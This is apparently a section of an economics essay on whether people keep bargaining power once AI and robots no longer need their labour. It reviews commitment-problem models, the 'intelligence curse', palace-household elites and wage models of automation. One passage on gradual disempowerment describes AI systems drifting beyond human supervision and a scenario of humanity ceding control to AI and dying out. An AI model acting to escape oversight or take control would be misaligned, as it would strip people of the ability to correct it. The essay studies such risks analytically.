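In the model, the commitment problem reduces what the actor's promises are worth. If the actor promises people 45 a year for ever for building its machines, but they will be able to enforce only 15 a year afterwards, a far-sighted worker will value the promise at 15 a year. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining the economics prize it awarded to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, says the same commitment problem is why rulers' inefficient institutions often persist.

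In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite can prevent a revolt by promising transfers to the poor, but it may stop paying once the threat passes. If the poor can threaten revolt often, the elite has to keep paying, so they can believe its promise. If they can rarely do so, they cannot believe it, and the elite has to hand over power by extending the vote. A well-organised working class, which can threaten revolt often, is therefore less likely to win the franchise. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why nineteenth-century Germany introduced a welfare state while Britain and France extended the vote.

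Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper. According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the paper, the correction concerns the proposition containing this result. The exact dividing line between transfers and the vote should therefore be treated with caution, but the reasoning about temporary threats does not depend on where it falls.

Automated security would make the threat of revolt rare and keep it rare. In the model, a rare threat forces the elite to give up power while revolt is still possible. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. They argue that excluding a group becomes harder after political parties have formed. If part of that difficulty is the unrest that would follow, automation reduces it, and the security of a vote won before the threshold would depend on whatever still protected it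 afterwards.

Handing over assets first can, in principle, solve the problem. Suppose the actor gives the population machines that will yield 35 before the work begins. After the threshold, *d*ₚ is then 45 and *d*ₑ is 245. The population gets 50 and the actor 250, compared with 45 and 55 before automation, so both have good reason to agree. But the actor could take the machines back afterwards if people had only a 2 per cent chance of resisting, so it must transfer some power along with the property. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests giving each citizen a key to a portion of computing power that nobody else can activate, while *The Windfall Clause* (2019) relies on AI firms making a pledge in advance, enforceable by others, to share extreme profits.

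### Acting early and waiting

A population that expects to become weaker has a reason to act while it can. Suppose the machines already run, so joint output is 300, and people learn that automated security will arrive next year. Their chance of winning a revolt is 40 per cent now and will be 2 per cent once it arrives. This year and each of the next ten count equally.

A revolt now is worth 60 a year to the people for eleven years, or 660. To prevent it, the actor could hand over at most this year's entire output of 300. People know they will get only 15 in each of the ten later years, so the most they can expect from peace is 450, and they revolt. A binding promise of 60 a year would have been worth as much to them as fighting, and would have left the actor with 2,640 over the period instead of the 990 it can expect from a revolt.

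Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* gives the general condition. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts towards one side by more than the bargaining surplus, the amount by which the total to be divided exceeds the sum of what each side could secure on its own. This can happen even when both sides judge each other's strength correctly. Powell (2004) finds the same mechanism in models of coups, secessionist wars and wars between states. Fighting is more likely in a bad year, because there is less to offer. Access to loans makes it less likely, because the stronger side can then pay more at once. For an actor near the threshold, paying more at once would work only if people could keep what it paid them.

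If the decline is slow, however, there is no revolt. If the chance of success falls by 4 percentage points a year, from 40 per cent to zero over the same eleven years, a revolt is worth 660 in the first year and 540 in the second, so people who wait a year lose 120. The actor can pay them that out of 300. It pays 108 the next year and 96 the year after, and in the last three years it pays only the 15 that their work still earns. Over the whole period they receive 660, as much as a revolt was worth in the first year, and they live well for most of the years in which they are losing their leverage.

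James Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) reaches a related result for states that bargain over territory, where each piece of land makes its owner stronger in the next round. In his model, there is no war if the odds of winning one change smoothly with territory. The stronger state takes one slice after another, each too small to be worth fighting over. The weaker state ends up with almost nothing if a little territory changes the odds a lot, but the two settle at a stable division if it changes them only slightly. War can break out if the odds jump, for instance when one state gets across a mountain range. Fearon suggests that a dictator and an opposition bargaining over civil liberties could fit the same model. If so, an actor that installs cameras and drones a few at a time would meet less resistance than one that announces a date for switching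 everything on.

It is uncertain how often shifts in power cause real conflicts. Powell admits that the models are too general to fit seriously to data, and that the sides might offset a shift by spending more on arms. The best statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose control of a legislature tend to limit what their successors can do, for example by giving the governor a veto over individual budget items. He thinks this evidence has limited relevance to places with weak institutions, where it is much less clear what could make power shift so fast.

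The actor has an incentive to delay any transfer of assets and to reduce its dependence early, even at a cost. Suppose that, in the first example, a new machine costs 10 more than the workers it replaces but raises what the actor could make alone from 20 to 60. Joint output falls from 100 to 90, but the actor's income rises from 55 to 70, while the population's falls from 45 to 20. The actor would have this incentive to become independent even without the extra costs of outside finance that Edhan and Hellman assume.

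The actor would also refuse a project that raised joint output by 10 but raised the population's outside option by 20, because it would leave the actor 5 worse off. Powell describes rulers who turn down profitable investments that would help their opponents organise, and others who build wasteful projects because these help them stay in power.

The population's best time to demand assets is before the machines run, when the actor would still lose 80 from a general walkout. People who foresee an income of 15 should refuse to build the machines until they have been paid in assets they can keep. But a single engineer who refused would lose his wages without stopping the work, because somebody else would take the job.

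### More than two players

The model treats the actor as one player and the population as another, but either assumption could be wrong. Rival elites may compete for popular support. Suppose two of them are fighting over an economy worth 300, and the population's backing would raise the first elite's chance of winning by 10 percentage points or the second's by 15. That backing is then worth 30 to the first and 45 to the second. In the survey by Binmore and colleagues, a seller facing two buyers can expect at least what the lower bidder would pay, which is 30 here. If the population could bargain only with the second elite, an equal split would give it 22.5.

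This helps people who have nothing left to offer as workers, but only if they are useful in a fight. If automated weapons reduced the effect of their support to a tenth, the lower bid would be 3. The elites might also agree not to bid. Acemoglu and Robinson report that the British party leaders Palmerston and Derby colluded between 1859 and 1865 to keep the franchise out of parliamentary debate. And the winner has the usual reason to break its promises, unless it expects another contest soon.

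Insiders who are about to become unnecessary, such as engineers or army officers, could be better allies of the broader population. Acemoglu and Robinson formalise an older theory in which a middle class that holds power only temporarily gives the poor the vote so that the poor will support it later. They doubt that this happened in nineteenth-century Britain, because most of the middle class there expected to pay for any redistribution. Insiders who expect to lose their positions within a few years would have less to fear from redistribution.

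Bargaining power also depends on outsiders. Powell considers existing models limited because they include only two actors, and a third party that changes sides can transform the balance between the other two. He cites Fearon and David Laitin's study of thirty randomly chosen civil wars, which found that changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of the fighting. But the theory's predictions become much less definite with more players. Binmore and colleagues describe a three-player example in which any division can be an equilibrium if the players are reasonably patient.

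The population may be as divided as the elite. In the case where a revolt is worth 60, suppose half the people would accept 30, their share of that value, to stay out of it. If their absence cuts the others' chance of success from 40 to 10 per cent, a revolt is worth only 15 to those who remain. The actor can then prevent a revolt by paying 45 in total instead of 60, and it will pay most to whichever group could harm it most.

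People may also want something other than the largest possible share. *What is Work For?* (2026) examines why voters who would gain materially from redistribution often support right-wing populists, and looks for part of the answer in the value people place on work apart from its pay. Voters who value work this way may use their remaining leverage to demand jobs rather than assets. Those jobs would give them little protection if the actor could later do without their work.

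A single firm's independence also matters much less than the independence of owners as a class. Suppose one firm can make 90 without its workers and 100 with them, while other firms would pay the same workers 40. The workers leave and earn 40 elsewhere, so the firm's automation has cost them little. Once every firm has automated, the workers have only their own outside option of 10.

Owners as a group might prefer to automate more slowly if widespread automation made revolt more attractive, but none of them can slow the others. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite might similarly do better to accumulate less and avoid a revolution, but each member decides separately how much to save. Owners could therefore cross the productive threshold as a class without any of them having planned it.

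## The case that people lose their leverage once they are not needed

Three works from early 2025 start from the claim that governments and firms treat people tolerably well largely because they need them. All three argue that most people could fare very badly if that need ended, whether or not anyone planned it. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil because it could give governments and firms an income that does not depend on ordinary people's work. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a rich elite that withdraws from the rest of society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that even the owners of AI would stay in charge.

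### What being needed has bought

Drago and Laine give two reasons why the powerful look after other people. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect whether a ruler stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. A government that taxes wages therefore has a reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts, which make its citizens more productive. Similarly, when technology firms were short of programmers, they offered free meals and laundry because programmers could easily leave for a competitor.

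Self-interest is only part of their explanation. They give three reasons why states have taken better care of their people over the past few centuries: Enlightenment ideas, the wealth and technology that made help affordable, and the incentive to have educated and prosperous citizens. They expect AI to increase wealth, affect ideas in some complicated way, and remove the incentive. Their pessimism therefore depends on the incentive having been a major cause, which is hard to establish because all three grew together in the countries that became rich.

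Kulveit and colleagues divide people's influence over institutions into two kinds. Explicit influence is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. Implicit influence exists because institutions need people to function. Most tax offices rely on people paying without being forced, and armies rely on soldiers who might refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, so one that ruined its followers has tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues call this second kind "implicit alignment", where alignment means the degree to which an institution gives people what they want. They consider it the more important kind, and the easier to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody can say with much confidence how badly institutions would behave if it disappeared.

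### Why investment in people would stop

The intelligence curse is a chain of incentives. AI takes over paid work, so governments and firms get their income from AI. Spending on people then brings no return, so those who control the money stop spending it on them. People who have lost their wages also have fewer ways to make anyone change course.

Drago and Laine begin with "labour-replacing AI", which can do the vast majority of paid tasks, physical and mental, better or more cheaply than people. They expect the change to start in offices. In their example, a new system does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. Most firms would first hire fewer graduates, then lay people off after a bad quarter, and later replace managers too. Firms that held back would lose to competitors. Regulation, unions, high costs and cautious managers could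 slow this down, and physical work would take longer to automate because robotics is further behind.

They also assume that a few companies and states will control AI, because developing it takes so much capital, and that incentives tend to outweigh preferences in the long run. A government that wants to be generous may fall behind one that puts everything into AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite a similar argument by MacInnes and colleagues that, when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

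Schooling illustrates this chain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a school place costs the government 10 and raises the pupil's later taxes by 15. The government gains 5 by providing it. If AI lowers wages and the extra taxes fall to 6, the government loses 4. Parents may still want human teachers, which is why people often cite teaching as a job safe from automation. Drago and Laine reply that this demand would not matter if nobody had an incentive to fund the school.

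They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. They would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if rich countries' revenue started to look more like a rentier state's.

This could happen well before any government crossed the sufficiency threshold. In the example, a government could lose money on every new school place and still collapse within a week of a general strike. The curse would then set in while people could still do something about it. But they might wait too long, perhaps because the cuts fell mainly on children who had not yet started work.

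Falling investment in skills could also make people less useful. Carvalho points out that a program for coding contests went from matching the median participant to beating 85 per cent of participants. A teenager who hears this may decide not to learn to code. If enough others do the same, the program could beat 95 per cent of the next generation without improving. Firms would then automate more, which would give the generation after that even less reason to learn. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same loop, in which firms and students stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect machines to acquire it.

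The loop weakens workers, but it does not make the actor any less dependent on people. If machines cannot repair a power station, they do not get better at it because fewer people know how. An actor that still relied on a few hundred specialists might find that nobody had trained their successors, because it had let the population's skills decay too soon.

### Palace households

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, thinks AI and robots could end the need that owners of capital have always had for other people's skills and labour. Even feudal lords, who ruled by force, could not grow their own food or run their estates alone. They lived among stewards, clerks, butchers and blacksmiths, and had customary obligations to them. Because owners in modern economies also need workers, they have had an interest in public education, health care and good labour relations. An elite with capable robots would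 have no such interest, and Carvalho expects it might undo these reforms. It would also have no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that many people propose as the answer to mass unemployment.

Carvalho illustrates the withdrawal with a family that owns a car factory. The family sells cars and uses the profit to buy food and clothes and to pay cooks, cleaners and gardeners, and it pays tax at almost every step. With advanced AI, it could convert the factory to make robots, which would grow food and cotton on its land and do the housework. The family would have nothing to sell and little to buy, so the state would have no transactions to tax. The family would also meet fewer people outside its own circle, and he thinks shared identity and sympathy would fade as a result. He calls such estates "palace households".

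A single factory could not support a household like this for long, because its robots would need chips, metals and replacement parts from elsewhere. Carvalho says that families could at least partly supply themselves, and mentions in passing that an elite might instead form a club whose members trade only with one another. The club is much more plausible because its members could together own the whole chain of production, and they could exclude everyone else just as effectively.

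He goes on to suggest that the elite "might see no reason for the masses to exist" once machines could provide the services it wanted using less energy than people do. People need energy for food, heating and housing. Suppose twenty servants need 100 units of energy a year to live, and robots could do the same work with 30. An elite that had to choose between supporting the servants and powering the robots would save 70 units by choosing the robots. The servants would then not be worth hiring even at the lowest wage they could live on.

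Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that deserves attention because it would be so bad. He gives no probability, though he once calls the underlying possibility increasingly likely. He also allows that AI may produce abundance and unprecedented freedom. Without countermeasures, he thinks the damage could resemble what colonialism did to indigenous societies more than the effects of earlier machines. But for that to happen, AI and robots would have to become good enough, democratic institutions would have to fail, and the elite would have to feel no obligation to anyone else.

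Cheap AI would change the first part of his story more than the rest. If only a few companies could afford to build the best systems, they could take over suppliers, extract the profits of firms that depended on them, and punish a country by cutting off its access. Carvalho thought this less likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable and apparently inexpensive model in January 2025. If anyone could run human-level AI on their own computer, threats to withhold it would be ineffective. Governments might still restrict access for security reasons, and profits might go to large companies that sell applications.

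Mutual dependence can end without a monopoly. Carvalho expects that if AI is cheap, the winners will be people who already have capital and connections, whether or not they work in the AI industry. Cheap software could also help people outside the elite supply themselves, as the car-factory family does, but they would need land, materials and robots too. Wide ownership of those things would protect people far better than wide access to AI models.

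### Owners who lose control

Kulveit and colleagues agree that people could lose their influence as institutions stop needing them, but they do not assume that a small group of owners would gain it. In their account, this could happen without anyone wanting it. A company might delegate purchasing to AI because its rivals do, a ministry might let AI draft regulations because it is faster, and an investor might let AI control a fund because it earns more. Each decision makes sense by itself, but each leaves people with less to decide. Eventually the systems may be too fast and complicated for anyone to supervise, including their nominal owners.

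The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable and even richer than before, through investments or state payments, while most economic activity serves purposes they did not choose. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities. Relative disempowerment could keep people from noticing that absolute disempowerment was approaching, because output would be growing and few would have an obvious reason to complain.

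Owning capital may offer less protection than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that capital is not enough to keep anyone in power during rapid technological change. England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect, since the aristocracy lost to other people and remained wealthy for a long time. But today's owners could lose power to AI systems that manage capital better than they do, or to whoever controls those systems.

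Drago and Laine predict that labour-replacing AI will give a permanent advantage to those who are rich when it arrives. They argue that money is currently a poor substitute for talent, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to sell their time. But anyone able to pay for the computers could copy an AI that does research. Capital would therefore buy results more reliably than ever, and newcomers without it could no longer work their way up. This may be right for owners as a class, but it doesn't show that any particular owner would keep an advantage, since each would still have to compete with others who could buy the same talent.

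| Work | What drives the change | Who ends up in control | Does it need a sharp threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drago and Laine | Governments and firms cut spending that no longer pays | Those who held capital or AI when machines replaced labour | No, though the full effect needs AI that can do nearly all paid work |
| Carvalho | Short-sighted steps at first, then a choice by the elite to withdraw | A small elite with capital and connections | Yes, for the withdrawal, since the elite must be able to supply itself |
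| Kulveit and colleagues | Drift, as each institution follows its own incentives | Perhaps no person at all | No |

These differences affect which remedies could work. If an elite will choose to abandon everyone else, others can try to limit its power beforehand. Carvalho proposes a competition policy aimed at concentrated control, legislatures with some members chosen by lot, and AI systems that smaller democracies own. Drago and Laine want technology that keeps people economically useful, more democratic institutions, and defences against AI catastrophes, and they say the curse is not inevitable. Limiting or replacing the elite would do little against drift, because a new elite would face the same incentives. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence and restricting what AI may decide, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

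They argue that even a gradual loss could become effectively irreversible, and they list the search for such tipping points among the open research questions. One scenario they quote, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, nearly describes a sufficiency threshold for machines. In it, industries automate one by one until together they can sustain an economy without humans, and people then die out through pollution, exhausted resources or war. Critch put the chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AI and going extinct in some such way at about 50 per cent. This is a personal estimate, and the quoted passage gives no model to support it.

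### From neglect to harm

An actor with no reason to invest in people might simply leave them alone. People who had farms, tools and workshops could carry on trading with one another, much as they did before the machines arrived. Carvalho's energy comparison does not rule this out. It explains why an elite would dismiss its servants, but once they had gone, the elite would no longer have to supply their food and heating. Carvalho says little about how an elite with no reason to keep people alive would come to have a reason to kill them.

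The argument therefore needs a further premise, and the most obvious candidate is competition for scarce resources. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. Prices could rise beyond what people can pay, even while the economy booms. Suppliers might also stop making things for human customers if machines were the better market. Drago and Laine report related reasoning by the researcher Matthew Barnett, who notes that people, unlike AI, have a biological minimum wage because they have to eat. He guesses a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125.

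Suppose a field feeds ten people who can afford a rent of 5, and a data-centre company offers 50 for it (invented numbers again). If the ten are tenants, they lose their food supply. If they own the field, they can rent it to the company and use the 50 to buy food elsewhere. Competition for land therefore impoverishes tenants but enriches owners, as long as their ownership is secure. So the argument depends on the premise that most people own too little or cannot keep what they own.

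Both are plausible. Most people in rich countries live on wages and own no farmland, so neglect alone would harm them. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that people could become too weak to preserve their property rights. In the bargaining model, too, the actor gained by seizing resources from a population that could not resist.

How severe the competition becomes depends on what the machines are used for. A few thousand families would need little of the world's land, however lavishly they lived, but an economy that kept building more machines could need far more. Trammell and Korinek point to the large gap between humanity's energy use and the sunlight reaching the Earth. If energy use doubled as fast as output does in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, it would grow five-thousandfold in about 15 to 26 years, enough to close most of that gap. Growth would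 probably slow before then, but the threat to people's land still comes mainly from an expanding economy, or from rivals who are afraid to stop expanding, and much less from a contented elite.

Rivalry might also keep an actor from being generous. Drago and Laine argue that a state that taxed AI to pay for a basic income could fall behind others. How far behind depends heavily on how much it spends. Suppose two automated economies start out equal and would grow by 30 per cent a year if they reinvested everything. If one spends 1 per cent of its output on its people, it grows by 29.7 per cent, and after twenty years its rival is only about 5 per cent larger. If it spends 20 per cent, it grows by 24 per cent, and the rival ends up more than two and a half times as large. The share needed to keep everyone at a fixed standard of living would also shrink as the economy grew. So competition is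 a weak reason to let people starve in a very rich economy, though it could be a strong one in the early years, when support would still be expensive. It would remain a reason to take land, because growth does not create more of it.

The actor could also harm people because it feared them. People who are no longer needed as workers may still be able to revolt, and a state might prefer surveillance and force to permanent payments. Drago and Laine accept that the threat of revolt has persuaded some autocrats to provide welfare, but they do not expect this to last. A ruler who has bought people off can return to repression, and AI would make plots easier to detect and armed revolts easier to defeat.

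### Objections and replies

Commenters have challenged the comparison with oil. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, a commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* rejected the standard account of the resource curse. The record of rentier states is mixed. AI also differs from oil in that an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors, while an oil field keeps its value even if its owner does nothing. If competition drove the price of AI down to its cost, AI companies would earn no rents.

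Competition among AI companies would not break the chain, because the income would go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as land, power stations and chip factories. Drago and Laine expect landlords and energy companies to do very well. The curse requires only that income come from something other than people's work. Competition would change which owners became rich, but it would help everyone else only if they owned some of the scarce things.

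The same commenter argued that AI able to run the whole economy must already be dangerous, and that people would lose control of it before they lost their jobs, so the incentives of governments and firms would hardly matter. The commenter also complained that the text seemed to avoid the risk of extinction. In the full version, Drago and Laine call extinction the absolute worst case, and their first remedy is to prevent AI catastrophes. They expect more gradual progress than the commenter does, with several competing powers and robotics as a bottleneck.

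Their reply depends on a forecast, and the objection shows that the elite scenarios share a premise. Palace households are possible only if machines that can run mines, farms and police forces reliably obey their owners. The drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires less. Even if each AI system did what its user asked, the combined result could be one that no user wanted.

Drago and Laine think a strong democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. In their best case, voters tax AI and share the proceeds, creating a richer, more unequal and more static version of Norway, where the whole country benefits from a common source of wealth. But they doubt that people would choose redistribution on this scale through politics. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which finds that large reductions in the past came from total war, revolution, state collapse or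 plague. Their Norway would also leave out many people, because states would have little reason to support foreigners or admit immigrants whose work they did not need.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that if the state pays everyone an income from AI, people will no longer depend on employers but will depend more on the state, which will no longer depend on their taxes. Redistribution would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. People would be safe only as long as something other than their usefulness kept the government answerable to them.

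## The case that owners will go on needing many people

Factories sell most of what they make to ordinary people, so an owner who can dismiss the staff may still need the customers. Machine time also costs money, so owners would still have a use for anyone who can save some of it. Machines may be unable to do some work, and buyers may want a person to do other work. Economists have examined these possibilities, some of which would keep a great many people employed. Whether people would also keep their bargaining power depends on how much an owner would lose if most of them were gone.

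### Owners who need customers

In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) asks when rich owners would want to preserve a middle class to sustain their own sales. In his model, goods are ranked from necessities to luxuries, and everyone buys one unit of each, starting with the most basic, until their money runs out.

Anyone can make any good by an old method that takes c_O hours of ordinary labour per unit. Each good also has a modern method that takes only c_N hours but needs a fixed team of skilled staff. A single owner, whom Saint-Paul calls an oligarch, controls the modern method for each good. If an hour of ordinary labour costs 1, competitors using the old method would undercut any price above c_O, so the owner charges c_O and earns c_O − c_N on each unit. These earnings cover the skilled team's salaries only if enough people buy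 the good.

AI then replaces the skilled team. Every owner saves on salaries, but skilled workers were the people who could afford the more expensive goods. They now earn no more than anyone else, so the makers of those goods lose their market. An owner gains by being the only one to adopt AI, but if every owner adopts it, some are ruined.

Owners could repair the market by taxing profits and paying out the proceeds as a basic income. Suppose each person earns *l* from ordinary labour and receives a payment *z*. Without the skilled team to pay for, any good that ordinary people can afford is worth mass-producing, so the range of mass-produced goods is

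*j* = (*l* + *z*) / c_O

Profits per head of population are (c_O − c_N)*j*, and a tax at rate *t* pays for a basic income of

*z* = *t*(c_O − c_N)*j*

Putting the second equation into the first gives

*j* = *l* / (c_O(1 − *t*) + *t* c_N)

As an invented example, suppose *l* is 1, c_O is 0.1 and c_N is 0.05. People buy 10 goods with no tax and 13.3 with a 50 per cent tax. They buy 2.5 more goods with the first payments, tax on the profits from those goods funds another 0.6, and so on.

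The maker of good 5 gains nothing from this, because everybody can already afford good 5 and the tax would cut the profit on each sale from 0.05 to 0.025. The maker of good 12 sells nothing without the tax. A rate of one third is just enough for people to afford good 12, and it leaves the maker a profit of 0.033 per customer. If the government could not collect more than 20 per cent, people could afford only 11.1 goods. The maker of good 12 might then prefer the state to restrict AI, so that firms had to go on employing well-paid staff who could buy good 12. Saint-Paul calls this policy post-Fordism.

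Workers have no vote in the model, so the outcome depends on how the owners settle their differences. If one owner who makes fairly luxurious goods decides alone, the result is AI with a basic income, or limits on AI where taxes cannot go high enough. If the owners compete by offering money to politicians, policy maximises their combined profits. With the numbers above, combined profits are 0.5 without a tax and 0.33 with a 50 per cent tax, so the makers of necessities outbid the rest and there is no basic income. They may also pay to block AI if they expect it to bring public pressure for high taxes. Saint-Paul finds one exception, which is that owners who value staying in business for its own sake may bid enough to keep AI out.

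He also suggests in a note that a ban on AI could be a more credible promise than a basic income. A firm can try to avoid a tax on profits, but without AI it has to pay its skilled staff in order to produce anything. A ban would ease the commitment problem if it were harder to evade than the tax.

### An owner who need not sell

In the model, owners want sales to the public because those sales pay for the work of making goods that only owners buy. When there is no tax, mass-produced goods take up only half of all working hours. The other half goes into the owners' goods, which workers make by the old method because the market for them is too small for mass production.

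In Saint-Paul's model, AI replaces skilled staff but never ordinary workers. If machines did the ordinary workers' jobs too, they could make an owner's luxuries directly, and he would need neither profits nor buyers, like the car-factory family in Carvalho's example. Paying people to be customers would not help such an owner. If he hands out 100 and they spend it all with him, he gets his 100 back but has lost the goods. The maker of good 12 gains from a basic income only because the makers of the other goods pay most of it.

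A large market might still be worth having because it supports more kinds of products and lets each unit be made with fewer resources. Suppose that developing a medicine takes a million machine-hours and making each course of treatment takes one (invented numbers again). If a thousand families share the development, each treatment takes 1,001 machine-hours in total. If a million people share it, each takes two. Some products that would take too many machine-hours per buyer in the smaller market are therefore worth developing in the larger one.

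But the saving depends on the million people contributing, so they must have something to contribute. If machines do their jobs better, they could contribute only their savings, land or other property. An owner who could take that property would not have to sell them anything to get it.

New ideas are a better reason to want other people around. Standard growth models tie the pace of discovery to the number of researchers, which a larger population can raise. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens if AGI can do science as well. Knowledge then grows with the supply of computing power, and output grows at

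*g* × (1 + 1/β)

where *g* is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing power grows by 10 per cent a year and β is 2, output grows by 15 per cent a year, even if the population is shrinking. An elite would therefore lose discoveries by shutting everyone else out only for as long as people had ideas that its machines could not produce.

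### What an hour of work is worth

A producer who is better at everything can still gain by trading with one who is worse. The reason is comparative advantage, and Ricardo gave the classic account of it.

Suppose a machine can make either 100 units of good A or 10 units of good B in an hour, while a person can make one unit of either. Each unit of B made by machine means 10 fewer units of A, but each unit made by a person means only one fewer. If someone spends ten hours making ten units of B, the owner can switch a machine from B to A for an hour and gain 100 units of A. The worker could have made only 10 units of A in that time, so any payment between 10 and 100 units of A leaves both of them better off.

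The same numbers limit the wage. An owner can get ten units of B by running a machine for $1, and so will never pay a person more than 10 cents for an hour's work. A ten-hour day then earns at most $1, which nobody can live on if food and shelter cost $3 a day. The limit also falls as machines get cheaper. When a machine-hour costs 50 cents, an hour of human work is worth at most 5 cents.

A tiny wage need not mean poverty if the prices of the things people buy also fall. Ten cents buys ten units of A or one of B, at least as much as an hour's work by hand would have produced. But growing food also takes land, and tenants would still have to outbid those who want that land for machines.

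*Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, discusses the argument that AGI could gain from trading with people even if it regarded them as people regard ants, because machine time spent on one job can't be spent on another. This argument from comparative advantage is correct, but everyone could be in work and still have almost no bargaining power. In the example, an owner who loses a worker loses at most ten cents an hour.

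How soon that would happen depends on the cost of machines as well as their abilities. *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), cites an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Employers who want profit would therefore have a reason to keep employing people, but an actor that wanted independence might pay the extra cost.

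### Tasks that only people can do

The ten-cent limit disappears if no machine can make B. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy in which machines cannot do some tasks. It ranks tasks by the computing power a machine would need to do them, and assumes that machines take over those that need less first. Every task is necessary, as in Trammell and Korinek's task model.

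In the model, people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. While there are many of these tasks, a worker earns more than a machine earns for its owner. Once there are too few to occupy everyone, some people have to compete with machines at the other tasks. All workers are paid the same wage, so everyone's wage then falls to what a machine earns for its owner.

This happens when machines can do a share K/(K + L) of the tasks, where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. The share is one half if the two are equal, and 91 per cent if there is ten times as much capital as labour. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations of the second case, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of the tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent.

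Even after workers had lost most of their pay, output would be zero if nobody did the last few tasks, so a general strike could still stop the whole economy. If workers could organise, they would have more bargaining power than their wages implied.

Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in skill. Those who can do the hardest tasks earn more and more but make up a shrinking share of the workforce, while everyone else's wage falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work. The owner of the machines would still need some people, but perhaps so few that the owner could recruit them all as loyal insiders.

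Whether wages rise or fall depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, because new machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. With the parameters Korinek and Suh use, wages grow fastest when machines take on 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and stop growing above 18 per cent. These figures assume that the economy saves 56 per cent of its output, which is very high. If it saved 30 per cent, the same formula implies that wages would stop growing above 5 per cent.

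Restrepo assumes that machines can do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't have to. Energy, food, logistics and security are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and literature are probably supplementary. He suggests that academic economics is supplementary too.

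Restrepo explains why machines will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage seems to imply that they should leave some of it to people. The number of people is limited, so if machines made ever more A and people made all the B, the shortage of B would limit total output. Machines therefore end up making both. A person doing bottleneck work then earns what it would cost to have a machine do it, as in the ten-cent example. Some supplementary work may stay with people for good, but only because they do it for less than a machine would cost.

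| Model and scenario | Assumption | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year | Falls slightly |
| The same, with a fixed resource such as minerals earning 10% of income | As above | Peak after about 10 years and reach the machine's level after about 25 | Falls to a low level |
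| Sudden burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 | Falls, then partly recovers |
| AGI within 20 years | Machines can do every task by year 20 | Rise a little, then collapse before year 20 | Tends to zero |
| AGI within 5 years | Machines can do every task by year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years | Tends to zero |
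| Restrepo | Machines can do all work, and computing power grows without limit | Settle at or below the cost of a machine doing the same work | Tends to zero |

The second row weakens the argument that people will stay necessary because there will always be tasks for them. Scarce minerals slow down investment, and automation then outpaces it even though some tasks always remain for people. But Korinek and Suh also find that if AI speeds up research, wages can start rising again after a collapse, because technical progress raises the return to labour along with everything else.

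The two papers seem to disagree about workers' pay. Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse, whereas Restrepo finds that workers as a group earn more with AGI than they did before it. He argues that a small part of the workforce could move to a zone without AI, work in the old way, and produce as much as before. A competitive market must therefore already be paying them at least that much outside the zone.

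Most of the disagreement comes from the starting point of the comparison. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computers. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is also no lower than it would be with no automation, but partial automation first raises it well above that level. Their parameters imply a wage of about 1.4 at the start of the simulations and 0.5 after the collapse, a loss of nearly two thirds. For people who already live with a good deal of automation, the comparison with a partly automated economy matters more.

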